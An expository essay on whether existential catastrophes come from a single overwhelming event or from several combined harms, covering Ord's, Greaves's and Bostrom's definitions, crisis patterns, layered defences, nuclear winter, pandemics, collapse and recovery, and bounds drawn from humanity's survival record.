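# Existential catastrophe from one event or from several: single blows, slow decline, coinciding disasters and last straws

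## What counts as one hit and what counts as several

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. People could survive the second kind. In a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord described two such outcomes: a world in ruins, where civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime rules everywhere permanently.

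A one-hit existential catastrophe is caused by a single event so overwhelming that it would destroy even a healthy world. A multi-hit catastrophe is caused by several harms, none sufficient alone, that wear humanity down, strike at the same time or set each other off. Neither label is a standard term in research on existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), makes a similar distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks from AI.

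*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the study of existential catastrophe to the last two decades and divides it into three waves of research, with different definitions of even the key terms. Some researchers start from the worst outcomes and ask what could produce them, while others start from economies, ecosystems and food supplies and ask how crises develop there. Counting the hits that lead to a catastrophe requires some of both approaches.

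### Hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response

A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale from which recovery may be possible. The threshold for what counts as one is a matter of convention. The review *Extinction of the human species* lists one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) also uses 10%, but as a rough guide rather than a rule. A disaster of that size would leave more than seven billion people alive. Whether it became an existential catastrophe would depend on the survivors' condition and on what further disasters followed.

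Gideon Futerman's talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022) used a peanut allergy to explain the four parts of a disaster. The peanut is the hazard, the thing that does the damage. The allergy is the vulnerability, the property of the victim that makes the peanut dangerous. Exposure is being in the same room as the peanut. Response is what people do about it, for instance whether anyone nearby has an adrenaline injector and knows how to use it.

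On a planetary scale, the hazard might be an asteroid or a pathogen, and the vulnerability might be the world's reliance on a handful of staple grains. Exposure becomes harder to separate from vulnerability. Air travel can turn a local outbreak into a pandemic, so Arnscheidt and colleagues count the airline network as part of the world's vulnerability. Responses can also make things worse. When food prices jump, some governments restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further.

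### Must a catastrophe be a single event?

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, Ord uses "catastrophe" in what he calls its usual sense, "a single decisive event", and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad when taken together. For him, a true existential catastrophe would be the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh quotes this passage as a statement of the conventional view that the end would be sudden and cataclysmic.

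One can accept Ord's wording without accepting that picture. A decisive moment need not be dramatic or have only one cause. If a century of decline carried humanity past the point of no return, passing that point would be decisive even if nobody noticed. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes a case of this sort, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly has the technology to stay in power forever. People reasonably go on hoping to overthrow it. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, not when they find out about the technology.

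One of the definitions that Greaves surveys does without a single event altogether. It places the catastrophe between two times, t₁ and t₂. Let V(t) be the expected value of humanity's future at time t, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their chances. Set the zero of the scale at immediate, painless extinction. An existential catastrophe then occurs between t₁ and t₂ if

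V(t₁) − V(t₂) > α × V(t₁)

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but considers 50% reasonable too.

The formula doesn't limit how far apart the two times are, or how many things go wrong between them. Suppose humanity suffers a series of setbacks, each of which removes 20% of the remaining expected value. Each loss is well below both values of α. But after four setbacks only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the original value remains, so the total loss exceeds 50%. After eleven, less than 9% remains, so it exceeds 90%. The whole series is then an existential catastrophe, although no single setback was. On Ord's wording, the existential catastrophe would instead be the step that made the loss irreversible, if there was one.

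### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic sorting of existential catastrophes, in *Existential Risks* (2002), has four classes, none of them defined by the number of causes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a stage at which technology has extended people's capacities far beyond today's. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

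These classes describe how things end up and, in part, how quickly, so a single class can hold both one-hit and multi-hit cases. Bostrom's crunches include one with a single cause, a repressive world government that halts progress for good. They also include a cataclysm that destroys modern technology after earlier generations have used up the easily mined coal, oil and minerals, so that the survivors cannot recover. This second case takes two harms, because people might manage without the easy coal if they still had the technology, and might rebuild the technology if the coal were still in the ground.

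### How crises build up

For the ways in which harms combine, the most useful source comes from outside the study of extinction. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, set out to explain why several global crises struck together in 2008 and 2009. They define a stress as a force that will move a system away from its current state if nothing opposes it. Coping capacity is the system's ability to stay as it is, or to change without catastrophe. Overload begins when

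stress ÷ coping capacity > 1

so a system can fail because the stress has grown, because the capacity has shrunk, or both. A crisis is a sudden event, or a closely connected series of events, that does significant harm to a large number of people in a relatively short time.

They describe three patterns. In a "long fuse big bang", stress accumulates slowly until the system shifts abruptly. In "simultaneous stresses", two or more stresses combine within one system. In a "ramifying cascade", a sudden and severe disturbance at one point of a tightly connected network spreads along its links. They add that each pattern rarely appears alone.

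The multi-hit pathways correspond roughly to these patterns. Slow decline, the gradual loss of capacity, and the last straw, a modest shock that brings down a weakened system, both belong with the long fuse. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015), a plain-language summary of the paper, explains the long fuse by the straw that broke the camel's back. But a long fuse always ends in a sudden crisis, and humanity could in principle dwindle away without one, so the scheme doesn't cover every slow decline. The long build-up may also come from a single stress, in which case there is only one cause.

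In a perfect storm, separate shocks overlap in time and together do what none would do alone. This is closest to what Homer-Dixon and colleagues call simultaneous stresses, though those can also include slow pressures. They dislike the phrase "perfect storm" because it implies that the crises coincide by chance. They think the crises coincide because of common causes, such as the growing connections between the world's economies. The term can still be useful if one leaves open whether the overlap is accidental.

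Homer-Dixon and colleagues also distinguish stresses that are each necessary from stresses that could each suffice. An outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease, for example, requires both the pathogen and the mosquito. They link this "and" relationship to stresses that multiply, and the "or" relationship to stresses that add up. That link doesn't always hold in a system with a threshold. If the coping capacity is 10 and two stresses of 6 arrive together, they add up to 12 and the system fails, yet both were necessary because neither would have broken it alone. The number of hits therefore depends on how large each stress is compared with the capacity.

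A ramifying cascade begins with a severe disturbance, but a small disturbance may also set off a cascade if it is the last straw. A cascade need not involve several hits. For example, a nuclear war could cool the planet and starve people far from any explosion. If the war would have done this even to a healthy world, it counts as one hit that kills through a chain of failures.

Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that work of this kind typically deals with catastrophes smaller than those that worry researchers on global catastrophic risk. The patterns describe how known crises unfolded, but they are not evidence that the same processes could cause human extinction.

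In their 2024 analysis of how global crises become entangled, Michael Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues separated stresses, triggers and crises. The stress is the pressure that builds up, the trigger is the event that turns it into open failure, and the crisis is the harm that follows. Much confusion about "the cause" of a disaster arises because one person names the stress and another names the trigger.

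### Number, speed and size

The number of causes behind a catastrophe is a separate question from how fast the end came and how large the final trigger was, though the three are often confused. A single cause need not bring a quick end or strike as one huge blow, and the end need not be slow or the final trigger small when there are many causes.

A single cause can bring about a slow end. Bostrom classes conquest by a hostile alien civilisation as a whimper only because humanity would by then have spread so widely that the conquest would take a long time. He also discusses a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical physics disaster in which a bubble of destruction expands at the speed of light. He counts it as a bang if it begins in an accelerator on Earth today, and as a whimper if aliens trigger it once our descendants occupy a large region of space, although the physics is the same in both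 cases.

A less exotic example is a war with hydrogen bombs. In a 1955 manifesto that Beard and Torres quote, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that such a war might end the human race, with sudden death "only for a minority" and "a slow torture of disease and disintegration" for everyone else. This example involves a single war, but most people would die slowly after it.

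The crisis of 2008, by contrast, had many causes that had been building for years, but the collapse took months. Homer-Dixon and colleagues trace the crisis to years of cheap credit, loose regulation, rising demand for oil and declining output from older oil fields. Oil rose from 90 dollars a barrel in January to nearly 150 in June. They suggest that expensive petrol then made houses in distant American suburbs unaffordable, which pushed up mortgage defaults, though they concede that researchers do not agree on the trigger. In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, banks stopped dealing with each other, and world trade collapsed.

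The size of the trigger is also a separate matter. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. This never endangered the world, but the damage was out of all proportion to one stuck ship. A large trigger doesn't prove that it acted alone, either. If an asteroid struck during a worldwide famine and killed the last survivors, but a well-fed world would have pulled through, the catastrophe would still be multi-hit despite the enormous final blow.

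### A test with two questions

One can classify an event, whatever its speed or size, by asking whether it would have been enough to cause the catastrophe in a healthy world, and whether the catastrophe would have happened without it.

| | The outcome would not have come without it | The outcome would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| It would have sufficed in a healthy world | A one-hit catastrophe | A fatal blow to a world that was already doomed |
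| It would not have sufficed in a healthy world | One hit in a multi-hit catastrophe | Usually a bystander |

Futerman illustrates the distinction with two cases. In the first, a nuclear war kills everyone but one person, who then trips on a rock and falls off a cliff. The war is a one-hit catastrophe, and the fall doesn't count as a second hit, because one survivor could not have continued the species anyway. In the second, a deadly pandemic spreads through international trade. Governments cut transport in response, and this together with climate change causes famines around the world. The disease and the famines cause extinction only in combination. The pandemic was necessary for extinction but would not have been enough in a healthy world, so it is one hit among several. If the transport cuts alone had caused the famines, the pandemic would have been a single hit that killed partly through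 hunger.

The word "usually" is in the table because the test can fail. Suppose that collapse requires a famine plus either a war or a pandemic, and that all three occur. Removing only the war or only the pandemic wouldn't prevent the collapse, so each seems irrelevant when examined alone, although humanity would have survived if neither had happened. The solution is to ask the test's questions about the war and the pandemic together.

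Another problem is that almost anything can turn out to be necessary for a catastrophe. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road, which changes who meets whom and which people are born, and leads a century later to a permanent totalitarian takeover. The takeover would not have happened without the help, but hardly anyone would call the help a hit. One solution Greaves considers is to count only causal chains that are reasonably predictable, or that would survive small changes in the starting conditions. A hit should also be harmful in itself, either to people or to the systems they live by.

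A "healthy" world is best understood as one at its ordinary strength for its time, with its usual trade, technology and crops, and with no unrepaired damage from earlier shocks. If "healthy" meant invulnerable, no event would ever be enough to destroy it. Requiring a world free of every weakness would leave hardly any one-hit catastrophes, because dense trade and dependence on a few crops would count as earlier blows, and Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the global system mediates nearly all global catastrophic risk. With the ordinary-strength baseline, a pandemic that could end humanity only because aeroplanes carried it everywhere is one hit. The same pandemic is the second of two hits if hospitals had not recovered from an earlier pandemic and humanity would otherwise have survived.

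## What one event or several must do to end humanity's future

Most disasters, even terrible ones, have almost no chance of ending humanity, because people notice harm and fight it, and they live in too many different places for it to reach them all. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort these obstacles into three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience, a word they use more narrowly than usual, stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

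### Getting past three layers of defence

People tend to give up activities that visibly hurt them, which prevents much harm without any plan. To end humanity's future, a danger must be one that this tendency fails to stop. An asteroid strike doesn't depend on human activity. The makers of a new technology may not foresee the harm, or may foresee it and still cause it by accident, and terrorists may intend it. When millions of people take part in something harmful, they may not know about the damage, as was long the case with asbestos, or they may know but fail to agree to stop.

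How much a response can achieve depends on how the damage grows. A large asteroid does worldwide damage at once, so no one can contain the disaster while it is still small. A nuclear war can grow in one or two enormous steps, because a few people in a chain of command control so much destructive power. An epidemic grows in many small steps, which gives governments more chances to stop it, unless a long incubation period hides the disease or distrust keeps them from cooperating.

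To get past the last layer, a disaster must either kill everyone or leave survivors who cannot continue the species. A toxin could kill everyone if it filled the whole atmosphere, and a pathogen could do so if people carried it wherever they went. Somebody might also hunt down the survivors. A disaster that left some people alive could still end the species by ruining their habitat, for instance by preventing harvests for years, or by taking away an ability that people need in the long run. The loss of such an ability might take thousands of years to cause extinction.

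For a single risk over a fixed period, such as a century, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and e is the probability that it ends in extinction once it is global. With invented numbers, if c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, then p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one factor halves p.

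The word "given" matters a great deal for one-hit catastrophes because a hazard bad enough to beat one layer may well be bad enough to beat the next. Suppose ten pathogens are equally likely to cause the next outbreak (these numbers are invented too). Nine of them have a 10% chance of spreading worldwide and could not kill everyone if they did. The tenth is certain to spread worldwide, and then has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Averaged over the ten pathogens, the chance of spreading worldwide is 19%, and the chance of killing everyone after spreading worldwide is 1%. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.2%. The true chance of extinction is a tenth of 10%, or 1%, which is about five times as high, because the tenth pathogen causes more than half of the outbreaks that spread worldwide.

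In a one-hit catastrophe, one cause gets past all three layers of a healthy world. In a multi-hit catastrophe, different causes get past different layers, or earlier damage weakens a layer before a later hazard strikes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted flights there, and the airport was so congested that planes had to taxi along the take-off route. They suggest that two global catastrophes in quick succession might similarly cause extinction, even if neither would have done so alone.

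They mention such interactions but do not model them. The simplest way to do so is to let the factors depend on the state of the world when the hazard arrives. The numbers below are also invented.

| | Healthy world | World weakened by an earlier disaster |
|---|---|---|
| c: a catastrophe begins | 10% | 10% |
| g: it becomes global | 20% | 60% |
| e: it ends in extinction | 1% | 5% |
| p: extinction | 0.02% | 0.3% |

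The hazard is the same in both columns, yet extinction is fifteen times as likely in the weakened world. If there is a 10% chance that the world is in that state, the overall probability of extinction is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.3%, or 0.048%. If the earlier disaster never happened, it would be 0.02%. The difference of 0.028 percentage points is the multi-hit part, almost 60% of the total. If the world had only a 1% chance of being in the weakened state, the multi-hit part would shrink to about 12%. The importance of the multi-hit route therefore depends on how much one disaster weakens the defences against another and how often disasters come close enough together for this to matter.

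Earlier damage need not weaken every layer of defence. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists. The weakening also need not come from a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a regional war could disrupt international cooperation without threatening the species, and that growing specialisation and interdependence may gradually erode resilience.

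### What a single blow would have to do

A blow that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez estimates that a population needs at least 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes, to keep the genetic diversity required to repopulate the Earth. Small groups have recovered before. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly.

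Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 99.999% deaths, which would leave 80,000 people, and 99.9999%, which would leave 8,000. To make extinction that likely, a single event would have to kill about that share of people or make the world unlivable for the survivors.

A pandemic could in principle cause human extinction, but no known disease has come near it. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, which is still far from enough. To cause extinction by itself, a disease would have to infect nearly everybody, including submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a disaster shelter, and then kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The review *Extinction of the human species* found no credible account of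 how a natural disease could do this.

Engineered pathogens are more worrying, because somebody could choose their properties. In one scenario in the review, an infection with a long incubation period and no early symptoms spreads to most of humanity before anyone falls ill. This would defeat the response layer, since nobody would know there was anything to respond to. It would also weaken resilience, because remote communities would have no reason to turn away visitors and supplies. Gopal and colleagues present the scenario as a path to the collapse of civilisation, which is much less severe than extinction.

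Mirror bacteria might be worse. These are hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, fearing that natural predators could not eat the bacteria and that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants would fail to stop them. Such an organism could kill people and destroy their food, so staying away from infected people might not be enough.

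Estimates of the danger from engineered biology differ widely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from this source extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from it at 1 in 30 over the next century, but this includes outcomes that leave survivors. Neither estimate is based on observed cases. According to the review, extinction is most plausible if one or more pathogens combined with other factors, which would often make it a multi-hit catastrophe.

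How nuclear war could cause extinction is better understood, but the gaps in the argument are more obvious. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sunlight for years, and harvests fail. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, while Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and milder effects. Even the larger toll would leave billions alive. To cause extinction, the cold would have to stop nearly all food production everywhere for longer than people could live on stored food.

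A nuclear winter would have difficulty killing everyone because the Southern Hemisphere would cool less. The models that Rodriguez cites show temperatures falling by 10 to 30 °C in the north but by 5 to 10 °C in the south, where some farming would probably remain possible in places such as New Zealand and Australia. Radioactive fallout would not reach everyone either. According to a 1983 estimate, a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals now hold closer to 2,500 megatons, which by simple scaling would cover 7.5%. That area could still include the homes of a great many people, but not of everyone. Nuclear winter therefore seems more plausible as the first of several disasters that together end humanity than as a single event that kills everyone.

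An asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that struck at the end of the Cretaceous, is a stronger candidate. It would affect the whole world from the start, so g would be close to 1, and the dust could prevent people from growing food for years. Researchers disagree about whether some people would survive. Such impacts are also very rare. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike roughly once in six million years, and the chance that an asteroid more than one kilometre across will strike in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000.

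*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) finds that a nearby stellar explosion is the only known natural hazard that present-day humanity could not hope to survive. This is the clearest natural example of an existential catastrophe from a single event, but it is also among the least likely. One estimate puts the chance at about three in a billion per year.

The case for taking single blows seriously therefore rests mainly on new technology. Natural hazards aren't aimed at anybody, and they leave survivors because conditions differ from place to place. An attacker who wanted no survivors could look for the places that the first attack missed and anticipate what people there would do to stay alive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the attacker could be a human or a machine. A new technology might also cause a disaster that nobody tried to prevent because even its makers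 didn't foresee it. Humanity's survival of volcanoes and influenza therefore doesn't rule out a weapon or accident sufficient to end its future, though these arguments don't show that one is likely.

### Would the survivors stay alive?

Killing most people could still lead to extinction if the survivors could not live without modern systems. Rodriguez defines the collapse of civilisation as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and effective government, failing together for more than six months. She then asks whether extinction would follow within about a generation.

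Her mildest case is a pandemic that kills half of humanity without damaging buildings, roads or the climate. She doubts that this would cause collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects violent competition for food until the population fell to a level the remaining supplies could support. The survivors could then live on those supplies for a "grace period" of a year to a decade while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and resources to keep going.

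She considers extinction exceedingly unlikely in that case, very unlikely after a nuclear war and nuclear winter that kill 90% of people, and fairly unlikely after a war with nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99%. In the last case, the survivors might live in bands of ten, each too small to last. But if they spread evenly over the land, a band would only have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She thinks some bands would join up within a generation, unless fear of violence or infection kept nearly all of them apart.

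Humans lived without industry for hundreds of thousands of years, but they had skills that most people now lack. More than a hundred men on the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, while the local Inuit lived well. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have manuals, knives, matches and neighbours who could teach them. She checked a popular survival guide for the knowledge that would have saved several lost expeditions and found most of it, though people who have read about seal hunting may still be unable to do it.

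The main reason for her optimism is statistical. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. With the same number of people in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, and with eight groups of a million it rises to 92%. But she finds it hard to believe that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of losing practically everybody.

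This estimate depends on the groups' fates being independent, as she acknowledges. If we add an invented 1% chance of some further event that kills all 800 groups together, the total probability of extinction rises to slightly more than 1%, over thirty times the original figure. Having many scattered groups protects very well against separate misfortunes but very poorly against a shared one. A nuclear winter would itself affect all the groups, though unevenly. If it drove all the survivors into one small region, a single further shock could kill them all.

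A place that protects people from one disaster may leave them vulnerable to the next. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which parts of the world could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and geomagnetic storms. It found none that was resilient to all seven. Australia did best across the widest range, but even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation. The qualities that help, such as isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government, sometimes conflict.

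Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent only an hour or two on several of the questions and relied on popular books and interviews for some of the answers. More importantly, she deliberately leaves out scenarios in which a second catastrophe follows the collapse or centuries of stagnation end in extinction. Her estimates are therefore evidence against the view that one collapse would quickly kill everyone, but they do not measure the multi-hit risk.

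### Would they rebuild?

Survivors could live on as farmers for thousands of years and still never regain what humanity had lost, which would be the world in ruins that Ord describes. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, diagrams the routes to existential catastrophe. Some harmful events lead to it directly, while others first cause a collapse and lead to it only if recovery fails. Seed banks can help only on the second route.

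Few people have studied whether recovery would succeed. 80,000 Hours says in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that no university has a department for the subject. *How Worlds Collapse*, a volume about societies that collapsed or withstood disaster, has a chapter on it by Haydn Belfield, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk".

Ord expects that rebuilding would be easier and faster than building the first time. Survivors would know that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible, and they would find books and machines to copy. But rebuilding could also be harder because, as in Bostrom's crunch, the easily mined coal and oil would be gone. Old blueprints may require materials that are no longer cheap, such as the plastics in computers. If civilisation fell several times, each attempt to rebuild would use up more resources, while the surviving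 knowledge would not necessarily grow.

Baum says that Bostrom and Ord argue only briefly that a full recovery is very likely in most cases, and that a more detailed analysis he published with colleagues in 2019 is less optimistic. Nobody can check either view against experience, because no modern global civilisation has ever collapsed.

Ord gave some numbers in a comment on an online forum. His working assumption for many risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions, was that collapse is something like ten times as likely as direct extinction but that recovery has a 90% chance. If d is the probability of direct extinction, the route through collapse contributes

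10d × (1 − 0.9) = d

The two routes then contribute equally, so counting both doubles the total. This is a rule of thumb, and the result depends heavily on the chance of recovery. The collapse route adds only a tenth of d if that chance is 99%, but five times d if it is 50%. The result also depends on the assumption that collapse is ten times as likely as direct extinction. If direct extinction from a nuclear war is as unlikely as Rodriguez believes, that ratio could be far higher, and most of the existential risk from such a war would come from failed recovery.

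Even if humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering seven times in a row is only 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Bostrom thinks such cycles of collapse and recovery are unlikely, because humanity would sooner or later either die out or become advanced enough to be safe. Baum mentions that severe solar storms might cause them by knocking out electrical civilisations every few centuries, before any had protected its power grid or settled other planets.

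When humanity fails to recover from a disaster, the existential catastrophe may have taken one hit or several. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers, followed by another disaster that kills the last people but that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. The extinction takes two hits. But if the war alone made recovery impossible, the existential catastrophe took only one, because humanity had already lost its future. If people would have rebuilt but for the later disaster, both the extinction and the existential catastrophe are multi-hit.

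Ord's doubling leaves out part of the multi-hit risk. He says he did not count the ways one danger makes others worse, such as the effect of living on the brink of nuclear war even if the war never comes.

### What humanity's survival so far can tell us

*Homo sapiens* has lived through at least 200,000 years of eruptions, impacts, epidemics and ice ages. If natural extinction were likely in any given year, this would be very surprising. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn the thought into a calculation. With a constant extinction rate μ per year, the probability of surviving for t years is

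P(survival) = e^(−μt)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. With t at 200,000 years and an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. They conclude that the true annual risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. If one counts the two million years of the whole genus *Homo*, the second figure falls to 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% per century.

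The bound covers all natural causes together, including unknown ones, so it does not require a list of every danger. Because early humans faced natural disasters that coincided as well as ones that came alone, it applies to both one-hit and multi-hit extinction, provided that the causes are natural and have not become more dangerous.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that humanity's record of 200,000 years is evidence of a low natural extinction risk, even though only a surviving species can examine its own record. If the risk were high and humans had merely been lucky, they would normally find a much shorter record. Suppose the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 and a species usually took a million years to develop science. Nearly all such species would die out first, and the few that succeeded would typically have done so after only about 1,000 years. In the researchers' simplest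 model, correcting for the fact that only survivors can examine their record changes the bounds on the risk by less than a factor of two.

The answer fails if science necessarily takes about 200,000 years, because every observer would then find a long record of survival, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible. Some people in Africa made advanced tools and art as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so development could evidently run at very different speeds. They also find no conflict between their bounds and the fossil record of mammals and other human species.

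The bounds apply only to extinction risks that have stayed constant or fallen. The record contains nothing about nuclear weapons, and modern conditions can make even a natural hazard worse. A disease that once killed an isolated group could now travel by air. For a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the most cautious bound, and by at least 870 under the tightest.

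### A different target

Baum accepts that humanity has probably not survived by luck alone, but thinks researchers have been too reassured by its record of survival. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its modern, interdependent form is far younger. The survival of civilisation is a separate matter from the survival of small bands of hunter-gatherers.

For most of human history, a moderate solar storm did practically no harm. The Carrington event, a storm in 1859, disrupted the telegraph, and estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. Today, one could damage power grids and satellites and cause trillions of dollars in losses. Existing studies do not suggest that civilisation would collapse, but Baum notes that nobody has examined this directly. Even stronger storms struck in 775 and 994. People have survived solar storms for 200,000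 years, but we cannot tell from that record whether people who depend on electricity would fare as well.

Other natural events might do their worst damage through modern weapons and technology. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the Earth or its atmosphere and prompted some military reaction. In a tense moment, a country might mistake the explosion of such an object for a nuclear attack and retaliate. He also describes a "double catastrophe" in which a pandemic interrupts geoengineering that cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The warming that the particles had masked would return abruptly while societies were still struggling with the disease. The case is multi-hit if people could have survived either the pandemic or the sudden warming alone.

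Modern conditions have also made humanity safer in some respects. Humanity is larger, more widely dispersed and better equipped than it was, with medicine and the ability to track asteroids. Baum recognises this and does not estimate the overall risk. He concludes only that natural risks may be larger than one would infer from the survival record, and that researchers have to study each hazard together with the society it would strike.

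The disagreement is partly about what each side measures. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues bound the risk of extinction, while much of Baum's argument concerns collapse. To compare the two, Baum defines a weight w, the expected long-term loss from a collapse divided by the loss from extinction. At w = 0 the collapse makes no difference to the distant future, and at w = 1 it is as bad as extinction. If a successful recovery restored everything of long-term value and a failed one lost everything, w would be the chance that recovery fails. Ord's 90% chance of recovery would then give w = 0.1.

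Even a small chance that a collapse would be permanent can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that natural hazards now had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a collapse, and that one collapse in ten was permanent. The annual risk of existential catastrophe would then be 1 in 10,000, almost nine times the bound of 1 in 87,000 on natural extinction. If natural hazards caused a collapse only once in a million years, the risk would be negligible. The long record of human survival cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because for nearly all of that time there was no global civilisation to collapse.

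## Slow decline: how gradual loss could end in catastrophe

A civilisation needs constant repair. Roads crack, soils lose nutrients and skilled people retire, and people ordinarily make up for these losses about as fast as they occur. A decline begins when losses occur faster than repairs. It can go on for a long time because each year's loss is small enough to tolerate, and it becomes hard to stop once it damages the ability to make repairs. For example, a country that closes its engineering schools saves money at first, but later has too few engineers to replace its bridges.

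A toy model shows how much the means of repair matter. Let C be a society's capacity, set at 100 to begin with. Suppose that each year it loses D units of capacity and rebuilds 5% of whatever it has (the numbers are invented). Then

C next year = C + 0.05 × C − D

If D is 5, capacity stays at 100. If D rises to 6, the society loses one unit in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice. But it then has only 99 units to rebuild with, so it loses slightly more in the second year, and more again in the third. After ten years it has 87 units left, after twenty it has 67, and in the 37th year it runs out. If it had kept rebuilding five units every year, the decline would have taken a century.

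Many large mammals seem to have died out because they could not replace their losses. Jacob Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a survey of past disasters and extinctions, lists 33 species of mammals heavier than a tonne, of which 26 disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with only 23 of the 215 species that weighed between 10 and 50 kilograms. In the account Steinhardt finds most persuasive, human hunters pushed deaths above births in many species, and extinction followed over several millennia, with climate change as a contributing cause. The biggest animals bred slowly, which made their losses harder to replace. The hunters also ate many other things, so their numbers did not fall when one kind of prey became scarce, as a predator's normally would, and the prey had less chance to recover.

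Could humanity dwindle away like this? If the population shrinks at a steady rate s per year, the time it takes to fall from 8 billion to 1,000, the upper end of Rodriguez's range for a viable population, is

t = ln(8,000,000) ÷ s

At a decline of 1% a year, that would take about 1,600 years, and at 0.1% a year about 16,000. The calculation assumes that every community shrinks. If just 1% of people belonged to communities that grew by 1% a year, those communities alone would number 8 billion after about 460 years. A slow extinction therefore requires a pressure that affects everyone and never eases. Hunting put such a pressure on the giant mammals, but it is hard to name one for people.

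### Decline with and without a final shock

A decline that ends humanity's prospects by itself is more likely to do so by making a bad situation permanent than by killing everyone. Billions of people might survive but permanently lose the ability to run an advanced economy. Or, as some AI researchers fear, they might gradually hand over control of their institutions to machines and be unable to take it back. Either could happen without a final shock, and a shock would change only the timing.

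In other cases, decline only makes a society more vulnerable to a later shock. The Maya city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived the earlier one with few signs of trouble, but the later one coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, says he thinks the main difference was that war and inequality had divided Caracol by the time of the second drought. One city is weak evidence, since other things may also have changed between the droughts. But if Kemp is right, either more rain or less war might have spared Caracol the crisis.

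The archaeologist Tim Kohler makes the same point about states in general. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), he says that droughts and other disasters matter, but that many of them only trigger a collapse, and that whether they succeed depends on the society's internal condition.

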